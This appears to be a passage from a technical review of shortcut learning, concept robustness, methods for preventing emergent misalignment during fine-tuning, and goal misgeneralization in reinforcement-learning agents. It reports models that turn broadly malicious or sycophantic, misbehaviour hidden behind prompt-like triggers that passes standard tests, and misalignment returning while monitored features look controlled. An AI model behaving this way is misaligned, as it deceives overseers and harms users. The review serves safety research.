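A shortcut is easy to find if it appears in the list of concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes concept bottleneck models trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The models had both bird and background concepts available and relied on the background ones. Retraining with only the bird concepts raised worst-group performance by 6 to 13 points. Deleting the background weights without retraining worked much less well. In one model, it raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 40 points but lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water by 53 points.

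If the "wing shape" detector itself responds to water, neither deleting background concepts nor perturbing the concept values helps. Suppose one detector responds to the wing and another to water, but both give the same value for every training image because the training set contains no counterexamples. In latent adversarial training at the concept layer, the image affects the loss only through $f(x)$, so the two detectors have the same loss at every limit on perturbation size. The perturbation can change how much weight $g$ gives to "wing shape", but it doesn't make training favor the detector that responds to the wing.

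Koh and colleagues tested bottlenecks on images of birds cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against its own type of place, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled which species went with which type of place. The table compares the results with those of separate models for ordinary bird photographs.

| Model | Wrong species, ordinary | Wrong species, shuffled | Wrong concepts, ordinary | Wrong concepts, shuffled |
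|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The bottlenecks did worse than the standard model on ordinary photographs and clearly better on shuffled backgrounds. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so a concept such as black wings appears on several backgrounds and correlates less with any one of them. But the background still determined every concept in training, because it determined the species, and all birds of a species had the same concept labels. A detector for black wings could have learned to recognize the backgrounds where black-winged birds appear. On shuffled backgrounds the bottlenecks got about eight of the 112 concepts wrong per bird, compared with about four on ordinary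 photographs. Some of the increase may come from pasting the birds into new images rather than from reliance on the background.

### Hiding the part that a concept names

Giving every image of a species the same concept labels also rewards a detector for predicting the colour of a tail that isn't visible. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors rely on the part they name. The researchers blacked out either that part or an unrelated one and measured the average change in the predicted concept value, which lies between 0 and 1.

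| Images and model | Named part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes, basic bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes, basic bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds, basic bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |

On birds, hiding the part named by a concept affected the model's prediction of that concept hardly more than hiding another part. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same when the tail was covered, which Raman and colleagues attribute to the model inferring the colour from the head or body. They consider newer designs such as the probabilistic bottleneck promising, partly because these did better on another test. On birds, however, the probabilistic bottleneck's predictions were stable whether the named part or another part was hidden, so this stability is no evidence that it uses the right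 part.

The other test searches for the change outside a concept's region that alters its predicted value the most. If $R_j$ is the region for concept $j$, the score is

$$\max_{x'} \big|f_j(x') - f_j(x)\big| \quad \text{with } x' = x \text{ on } R_j$$

In artificial images of triangles and squares, the shape in one position carried no information about the shape in another, so using other positions could not help a detector. The score for reliance on other positions was still at least 0.4 for every basic bottleneck and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Adversarial training left the score between 0.6 and 0.9, and raised it in networks with few layers.

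The same seven-layer design performs well when parts are hidden but terribly under this search. In ordinary use it relies mainly on the right region, but an extreme pattern elsewhere can override that region. Adversarial training usually prepares a network for small changes, and this search doesn't limit their size, so the failure is not very surprising. However, Raman and colleagues found that they could still change concept values strongly when they penalized large changes to the image.

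More varied training data seemed to help. Raman and colleagues measured how much a detector's values differed between images with the same true value for a concept, and the difference shrank as the training set included more combinations of concepts. The training sets with more combinations were also larger, so the extra images may explain part of the improvement.

### What adversarial training of the concept layer repairs

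A detector can also change its output when the named part has not visibly changed. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models*, searched for small pixel changes that altered the predicted concepts but not the final answer. Such a change to a knee X-ray could make the model predict a severe bone spur while the predicted grade of arthritis stayed the same.

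The defence was adversarial training on the images, with perturbations chosen to increase the concept error. The table shows how often an attack could erase a concept the model had detected. Hybrid training fits the concept detectors first and then the whole model.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
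| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Attacks that added false concepts also became less effective. On birds, the number of false concepts fell from 33% to 13% of the original number for joint training, and from 31% to 23% for hybrid training. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training is the most vulnerable because its concepts are more likely to correlate spuriously with the answer.

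Adversarial training makes the concept values much more stable, but Sinha and colleagues did not test what the detectors respond to. If small pixel changes disturb the outline of a wing more easily than a lake in the background, this training could make a wing detector rely more on the lake. In the X-ray experiment, when the attacker tried to change all the concepts at once, adversarial training reduced the average change in the hybrid model's concept values from 0.7 to 0.002. This may be partly because the detectors became less responsive in general, including to real bone spurs.

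Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, explain why earlier work disagreed about whether bottlenecks improve robustness. They used an image generator with its own concept layer, so they could alter either the generator's input or its concepts before the resulting image went to a classifier. On generated images of birds, the bottleneck resisted attacks on the generator's input better than a standard classifier did, but it was more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts. Any claim that a bottleneck is robust therefore has to specify what kind of change it is robust to.

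### When an attack on colour also changes shape

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a bottleneck whose concepts are attributes with several possible values, such as the colour and shape of a traffic sign. A separate small network recognizes each attribute. A probabilistic circuit, which stores how attributes and classes occur together, then combines their outputs:

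$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(y \mid a)\prod_{k} P(a_k \mid x)$$

Here $a$ runs over all combinations of attributes. Suppose an attack makes a red, round no-entry sign look blue to the colour network. The resulting combination may match no real sign, so it contributes little to the right answer. Chen and Zhao's robust version also counts combinations that differ from a class's known ones in up to $r$ attributes:

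$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of attributes in which two signs from different classes differ. Their traffic-sign dataset has four attributes and $d = 3$, so the robust version can tolerate one wrong attribute.

This worked well when the task was to add up five handwritten digits in an image and $r$ was 2. Under a strong attack on the recognizer for one digit, accuracy stayed above 80% with the robust version and fell below 40% with the original. On traffic signs, both versions reached more than 99% accuracy without an attack, but the robust version did no better than the original under attack. Attacking any one attribute significantly reduced accuracy on the others, often causing more errors than the robust version could tolerate.

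Chen and Zhao call this *attack propagation* and attribute it to spurious correlations. In their dataset, diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a network meant to recognize white may detect diamonds instead. The choice of signs makes such correlations strong, because signs from different classes share at most one of the four attributes, so any two attributes identify the class.

The results on digit images cast doubt on this explanation, though, because the correlations there are even stronger. Chen and Zhao allowed only ten sequences of five digits, and no digit occurs twice in the same position, so each digit determines the other four, apart from a little label noise. Yet the accuracy above 80% suggests that an attack on one recognizer seldom caused errors in more than two of the five. The digits occupy separate parts of the image, while the colour and shape of a sign occupy the same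 pixels. An attack on colour may therefore disturb the shape network simply because it changes pixels that network uses.

To separate the attributes, Chen and Zhao generated adversarial examples, each aimed at one randomly chosen attribute, and trained the networks on these alongside the original images. They reason that pushing a sign's colour away from white while keeping its diamond shape weakens the association between white and diamond. After this training, an attack on one attribute reduced accuracy on the others much less, and both versions of the model became more accurate under attack than the competing bottlenecks.

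This gives some support to the hopeful hypothesis, since a perturbation aimed at one concept made the detectors for other concepts less sensitive to it. But the same result would follow if adversarial training had made every network harder to disturb. Repeating the experiment with the same amount of perturbation, aimed at no particular attribute, would help separate the two explanations. A more direct test would be to show the networks a blue diamond. If the shape network recognized the diamond more often after training, and the colour network stopped classifying it as white, the training would have weakened the shortcut itself.

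### Sparse-autoencoder concepts in language models

Most language models have no layer of named concepts, so researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*. This small network rewrites a representation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, and researchers try to match each feature to a concept. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how stable these features are by changing a single word or word fragment in the input and measuring the share of the most active features that stayed the same.

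Changes chosen by an adversarial search reduced the overlap to only about 20–30%. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", replacing "Depot" with the programming term "UITableView" reduced it to 24%. A search could also nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text. Searches that targeted individual features could switch on or off more than 60% of the features selected.

Replacing one word with an ordinary synonym had a smaller effect. Across five combinations of model and autoencoder, it left a feature overlap of 66–73% and didn't switch any of the individually selected features. The strongest features therefore seem fairly stable under natural rewording, even though many others change.

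Li and colleagues also trained probes on the language models' representations to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful or about business. After the adversarial changes, the probes missed this property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. Li and colleagues conclude that the features are fragile while the underlying representation stays largely intact. But adding a stray programming term to a headline about a shop changes its content, so some features should change. The probes are also a limited check, because each detects only one property and most of the usual vocabulary remains in the text.

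A feature can be stable and still have the wrong label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that features that appear to represent reasoning can instead respond to particular words that often accompany it. Strengthening such a feature can make the model produce those words more often, which may be accompanied by more reflective text. The model's behaviour then changes as expected even though the feature represents a word. This criticism applies to single features, and reasoning may still be spread over many of them.

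### Checking that a perturbation moves the concept it names

A developer can make the relevant changes in the image and observe the wing detector's concept value. The table shows what three idealized detectors would do after adversarial training.

| Change to the image | Detector that uses the wing | Detector that uses the water | Detector that barely responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wing, same background | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
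| Same wing, new background | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| New wing and matching background | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| Small adversarial pixel change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Most robustness studies report the test in the last row, which can't distinguish the detectors. Ordinary test accuracy resembles the third row, where wing and background change together, so it can't separate the wing detector from the water detector. The tests in the first two rows can separate them, but they require combinations that may be missing from the training data, such as a waterbird's wing in front of a forest.

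The developer must also check the rest of the representation. Let $x'$ be the same photograph with only the wing changed, $h(x)$ the representation at the perturbed layer, and $s$ the supposed direction for wing shape. The perturbation imitates a real change of wing only if

$$\cos\big(h(x') - h(x),\; s\big)$$

is close to 1 across many birds and the perturbation has a realistic length. Dreyer and colleagues made this comparison for artifacts they had inserted themselves, and several common ways of finding directions did poorly.

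Evidence that a concept has changed should come from outside the concept layer. Zhang and colleagues detected concept changes with classifiers that take the generator's concept values as input, so a detected change doesn't establish that the wing in the finished picture has changed. People, or a detector that has passed the first two tests in the table, could check the pictures independently. If training also updates the layers below the perturbation, the developer has to keep repeating these checks.

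## Experiments that steer what language models learn

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built a dataset of short mathematics questions in which every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on it, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals, even on unrelated questions. If a developer wants the model to learn only the capitals, nothing in the data indicates this, just as nothing in Waterbirds without counterexamples favours the bird over the background. The two features here are properties of the model's answers rather than of an image, and researchers call them traits.

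The unwanted trait can be much more serious than a choice of language. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original case, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The original examples were consistent with both writing insecure code and being malicious in general, and the model had partly learned to be malicious in general.

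Measurements of the effect depend heavily on experimental details. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same rate of misaligned answers may misbehave in entirely different ways. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect less consistent in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. For example, the apparent rapid repair of misalignment mostly disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. A test of whether a method prevents the effect therefore needs a control model trained on the same data and asked the same questions.

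### Removing a trait or supplying it

One way to prevent a model from learning a trait is *concept ablation during fine-tuning*. At chosen layers, the developer replaces each representation with

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted concept. This is the earlier formula for concept ablation, extended to several directions. The projection affects both the model's computation and the gradients, and the developer removes it after training.

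The opposite approach is to supply the trait during training so that the model doesn't have to learn it. *Preventative steering* adds a concept direction to the representation, $h \leftarrow h + \epsilon v$. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) supply the trait with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. They train one adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and leave it attached while a second adapter learns the task. In all three methods, the developer removes the added direction, instruction or first adapter after training.

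A one-parameter model shows what each approach predicts. Let the training data show the trait at strength 1, let $m$ be the strength the model produces on its own, and let $s$ be the strength supplied. Training minimizes $(m+s-1)^2$, so it ends at $m = 1-s$. Under ablation, $m$ receives no gradient, like the linear readout's weight in the earlier example, so it stays at its initial value. The table shows $m$ after the developer switches off the intervention.

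| Intervention during training | Model that started without the trait | Model that already had it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate the trait's direction | 0 | 1 |
| Supply half the trait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Supply all of it | 0 | 0 |
| Supply one and a half times as much | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Push away from the trait by half | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ablation should keep a model that lacks the trait from learning it, but leave the trait intact in a model that already has it. Supplying the trait should weaken it in both models, and pushing the representation away from the trait should reinforce it.

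Real networks can use more than one direction to produce a trait. Under ablation, the error in this example stays at 1, so training keeps pushing a real network to produce the trait another way. Supplying the whole trait removes that pressure if the model starts without it. But a network can detect an added prompt, and may learn to show the trait only when a similar prompt is present.

### When training cannot use the obvious direction

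Nadaf tested ablation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious, and took the main directions of the difference between the two runs. Projecting out the subspace they span throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

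The model also failed to learn the narrow task, as its adherence to the bad advice it was supposed to learn fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf notes that this is not an independent finding, because both measures come from the same alignment score. Even so, the experiment didn't separate a narrow habit from its broad consequences.

If the projection was still on when the model answered the test questions, part of the effect could be suppression rather than a difference in learning, but suppression alone probably doesn't explain it. When Nadaf projected the directions out of an already misaligned model only while it generated answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a smaller test. Setting suspicious sparse-autoencoder features to zero during generation left the unwanted behaviour at 88%, whereas fine-tuning with the features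 at zero reduced it to 0%.

Blocking only the gradient had almost no effect. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the weight updates, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the filter. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) removed the component along a malicious trait from the gradients of the representation. The model still scored 89.6 out of 100 for malice, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. Both results contradict the simple model's prediction that a trait does not change when its direction receives no gradient, and the language models evidently learned the traits through other directions.

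Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, observed the same kind of detour over a longer training run. They found 20 sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment, and penalized the model for strengthening them. For features that increase with misalignment, the training loss becomes

$$L + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

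where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. Features that decrease with misalignment get the mirror image of this penalty.

Across six kinds of bad training data, one pass through the data with this penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by only 4% and incoherent answers rose by less than three percentage points. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing every layer after the penalized one did not prevent this. Replacing the penalized layer's representation with the original model's during generation did remove the misalignment, so the signal must have been present in that layer, in directions the 20 features did not cover. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu found and penalized new features as well, misalignment stayed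 lower.

Nadaf reports no return of the behaviour under the full projection in a second pass, so a complete block may last longer than a penalty. But in the penalized model, a developer who monitored only the 20 features would have seen them under control while the behaviour came back.

### When training supplies the trait

Tan and colleagues added an instruction to speak Spanish to every training example in the Spanish dataset and left it out during testing. The model then answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals. They also found that a single general instruction to be malicious reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow habit that each one taught. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model globally.

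Grant and colleagues compared inoculation prompts with preventative steering by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers written in capitals. They chose the strength of each method so that the model could still learn to use capitals about half the time.

| Training | Malice, out of 100 | Answers in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |
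| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Both methods reduced malice by about 60%, but they also reduced the harmless habit by nearly half. At stronger settings they prevented almost all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

The methods differed much more on a model that was already malicious. After further training on malicious answers, the model's score was 61.0 points lower with steering than with no intervention, but only 0.7 points lower with inoculation using three alternating prompts. In a milder case, a single fixed prompt worked somewhat better, reducing the score by 4.8 points, compared with 28.2 for steering. The simple model predicts a reduction from supplying the trait, and a negative $m$ if too much is supplied. Preventative steering fits this prediction well, because after training, without the added vector, the model's representations lay further from the malicious direction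 than the original model's did. The representations of the model trained with prompts had moved slightly towards that direction.

Without an intervention, gradient descent pushed the representation towards the malicious direction. Steering at the usual strength also reversed this push, while inoculation prompts reduced it to nearly zero. The prompts lowered the initial loss on malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36, as expected if they made those answers less surprising, whereas steering at the usual strength raised it to 3.97.

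In the simple model, the initial loss is lowest where the supplied trait matches the data, and the gradient changes sign beyond that point. Grant and colleagues found the loss minimum and the sign change close together, near a steering strength of 0.75. But full prevention took much stronger steering than the simple model suggests, apparently because one direction added at one layer supplies only part of the trait. The malice score after training was still 63.3 at strength 1 and 33.3 at strength 2, and fell to 2.8 only at strength 9.

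The prediction about pushing away from the trait also has some support. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) subtracted a misaligned direction during fine-tuning instead of adding it. According to Nadaf's summary, misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24% to 51%, while a random direction of the same length reduced it. Drake and Eberstadt think the optimizer compensated for the subtraction. The comparison used one training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

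Latent adversarial training could plausibly entrench an unwanted trait through the same mechanism, though nobody has shown this in these experiments. If the training answers contain the trait, weakening it inside the model usually makes those answers less likely and raises the loss. A search for the worst perturbation would then tend to weaken the trait, and training would strengthen it in response.

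### Nine pairs of traits

In many tests of these methods, researchers train a model to give bad advice and count the method as a success if the model misbehaves nowhere else. Riché and colleagues object that any method that stops a model from generalizing will look good on such a test. In nine setups across five model families, they instead paired an unwanted trait with a wanted one that should carry over to new questions.

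| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | States its confidence | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Cites academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertises products | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
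| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, without instruction training | Capital letters | Flattering agreement |

They compared inoculation adapters with inoculation prompts, preventative steering, concept ablation and KL regularization, which penalizes changes in the model's answers to neutral questions. To average over setups, they rescaled the wanted trait $d$ and the unwanted trait $u$:

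$$\tilde d = \frac{d-d_0}{d_{\text{safe}}-d_0}, \qquad \tilde u = \frac{u-u_0}{u_{\text{harmful}}-u_0}$$

Here $d_0$ and $u_0$ are the values before fine-tuning, $d_{\text{safe}}$ comes from training on data with only the wanted trait, and $u_{\text{harmful}}$ comes from training on both traits without an intervention. They limited both scores to between 0 and 1. A perfect method would score 1 on the wanted trait and 0 on the unwanted one.

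No method achieved this. The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompts or steering did. A second version added trainable gates, which learn when to weaken the frozen adapter. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. A third version, which also gated the adapter that learned the task, kept about as much of the wanted trait as training without an intervention and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as steering. On average, the three versions formed the frontier, meaning that no other method did better on both scores. Prompts and steering came next, followed by concept ablation and KL regularization.

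Riché and colleagues say the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the averages are wide and the ranking varied a great deal between setups. For prompts and steering, they used the best of three variants in each of the four misalignment setups, which should favour those baselines. However, testing three adapter designs gave adapters more chances to reach a frontier than testing one would have. Replacing the trained adapter with a random one of the same size gave results similar to no intervention, so attaching extra weights does not alone explain the suppression.

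Concept ablation's low ranking is evidence about only one implementation. Riché and colleagues derived the directions from how an inoculation adapter changed the representations, kept at most five per layer at three layers, and ablated only those that a language model judged relevant to the unwanted trait. Better directions might improve the result. Still, the setups required the model to keep a trait that appeared in the same answers as the unwanted one, which is a harder and more useful test than Nadaf's.

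The cipher setup shows that a model can learn a wanted trait without reliably learning the context it was trained in. The model saw French only in encoded form during training, yet with all three adapter designs it learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompts, which told the model to use the cipher, failed in this setup because the original model could not write it on request.

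### Traits that return with a familiar prompt

Training with a prompt shows a model only how to answer when that prompt is present, so the model may learn the trait for similar prompts and behave normally elsewhere. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this in seven setups. Prompts unrelated to either trait sometimes suppressed traits too, although they could not have elicited them. Rephrasing an inoculation prompt in many ways, so that no fixed wording could serve as a cue, often restored the wanted trait but usually brought back more of the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke conclude that, at least in some cases, part of the apparent benefit comes from the change of prompt between training and testing, but they could not determine how much.

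Inoculation probably doesn't work only by making the trait conditional on the prompt. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, training with random or neutral prompts left at least 95% of the malice in place. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and that prompts describing the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during the test, which would not happen if the trait were purely conditional on that prompt.

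Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training context. Harmless instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt, even some with the opposite meaning, sometimes triggered this misbehavior. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning in the training data, reduced the misbehavior but did not eliminate it.

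In such cases, the form of the prompt has become a spurious feature that determines whether the trait appears. Whether this counts as entrenchment depends on the comparison. Dubiński and colleagues note that the interventions they studied often reduce misbehaviour even when the cue is present. But in one experiment, models trained without inoculation claimed an unwanted identity 31% of the time, and inoculated models claimed it almost every time under the inoculation prompt. The inoculated models claimed it less often in ordinary use.

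A conditional trait may also be harder to remove because, like a trojan, it can stay inactive during later training on ordinary prompts. The evidence is limited, though some of it is encouraging. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Prompts that resembled the code data still produced more misalignment than ordinary prompts, but at a rate of only 0.41%. Those models had learned the trait without an inoculation prompt, so the result doesn't show how easily later training would remove a trait made conditional by inoculation.

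Inoculation adapters should leave less of a cue, because the developer removes the adapter and a user's prompt can't restore it. Riché and colleagues looked for hidden triggers in three setups where inoculation prompts created them. They found no new triggers with the plain adapter, a few weak ones with the gated version, and clearer ones with the version that gates both adapters. An automated search in two of the setups found none with the plain or gated version. The researchers describe this as weak evidence that such triggers are absent or much rarer.

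Suppressing an unwanted trait doesn't necessarily teach the right behaviour in its place. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used questions about greatest common divisors, designed to prevent shortcuts, to test models that tend to agree with users' false claims. A good answer had to reject the false claim and give the correct number. Inoculation prompting rarely produced such answers.

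## What this means for goal misgeneralization

An unwanted trait makes a language model's answers worse, but an agent, which takes a series of actions to achieve a goal, can also competently pursue the wrong goal. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents that learned simple video games by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward.

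Two other failures are easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization. An agent may lose its skill in a new situation and get stuck, or its developers may have rewarded the wrong thing. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes an example of the second failure in the Atari game Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so trained agents stay there and punch.

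| Failure | Acts competently in the new situation | Scores well there on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | No | No |
| Badly specified reward | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | No |

Langosco and colleagues make the first column precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One treats the path as an attempt to maximize some reward function $R$, and the other as the output of a fixed mechanism $d$ with no goal:

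$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward function or mechanism. Goal misgeneralization requires a low test reward and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal. The probability was 7% for a path that got stuck after the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition has no threshold for a low reward.

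The agent closely resembles the bird classifier, since both use a feature that stops working when conditions change. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe the difference from shortcut learning as one of emphasis, in that the shortcut in goal misgeneralization is a reward function. We have little basis for saying whether a classifier that mislabels a waterbird in a forest lacks a skill or has the wrong aim, but the distinction is much clearer for an agent that dodges every obstacle on its way to the wrong place.

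### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on varied levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent with the coin in random places. It usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

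The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. To test what the actor had learned to do, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The actor went through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. This suggests that the actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

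The coin had some influence on the actor, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization became much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

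But a little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. These agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

### Moving the coin inside the agent

Now suppose a trainer can't vary the levels but can edit the agent's representation of the coin. Let $c$ be +1 if the agent represents the coin as being to its right and −1 if to its left. Let $r$ stand for whatever makes it go right regardless, which is +1 in every level. The agent's move is

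$$a = w_c\, c + w_r\, r$$

where a positive value means right and a negative value left. In training, the coin is always on the right and the correct move is +1, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero, with squared error, reaches 0.5 for each.

The trainer now changes $c$ to −1 in some of the cases. If the trainer still rewards the same rightward moves, the weights must satisfy $w_c + w_r = 1$ and $-w_c + w_r = 1$. The solution is $w_c = 0$ and $w_r = 1$, so the agent learns to ignore the coin. If the trainer instead rewards moves towards the represented coin, the second condition becomes $-w_c + w_r = -1$, and the solution is $w_c = 1$ and $w_r = 0$.

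| Training | Weight on coin | Weight on going right | Move when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Perturb the coin, reward going right | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Perturb the coin, reward reaching it | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Perturb the signal to go right, reward reaching the coin | 1 | 0 | Left |

The last row is equivalent to swapping backgrounds on Waterbirds. The coin stays where it is, so the correct move doesn't change and the trainer can keep the label fixed.

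In reinforcement learning, the harmful version of this training is the default. The game rewards the agent for reaching the real coin, and editing an activation doesn't move that coin. If the trainer perturbs the agent's representation of the coin's position but leaves the game unchanged, the agent is still rewarded for going right. To teach the intended goal, the trainer has to either reward the agent for reaching the position encoded in the edited activations or move the real coin, which amounts to training on a new kind of level.

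The proportion of perturbed cases, $q$, affects only the speed of learning here. Gradient descent corrects errors in the sum of the two weights at a rate proportional to $2-2q$, and errors in their difference at a rate proportional to $2q$. With $q = 0.02$, the agent takes 49 times longer to learn which of the two signals to follow than to learn to go right. With one perturbed case in 10,000, it takes about 10,000 times longer, and a training run of realistic length might end before the agent learns which signal to follow.

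The argument that concept robustness prevents goal misgeneralization depends on three premises: the agent encodes the intended goal separately from its proxy, the perturbation changes one without the other, and the training signal then matches the intended goal.

### Whether the agent encodes the goal separately

The best evidence from a game-playing agent comes from a maze network that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the top right 5-by-5 corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, so it seems to have had both goals and switched between them depending on the situation.

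About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

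They also computed a direction for the cheese and another for the corner, each from the difference in activations between matched mazes. Subtracting the cheese direction made the agent pursue the cheese less, and adding the corner direction drew it to the corner. Doing both at once had both effects, which suggests that the network encodes the two goals at least partly separately.

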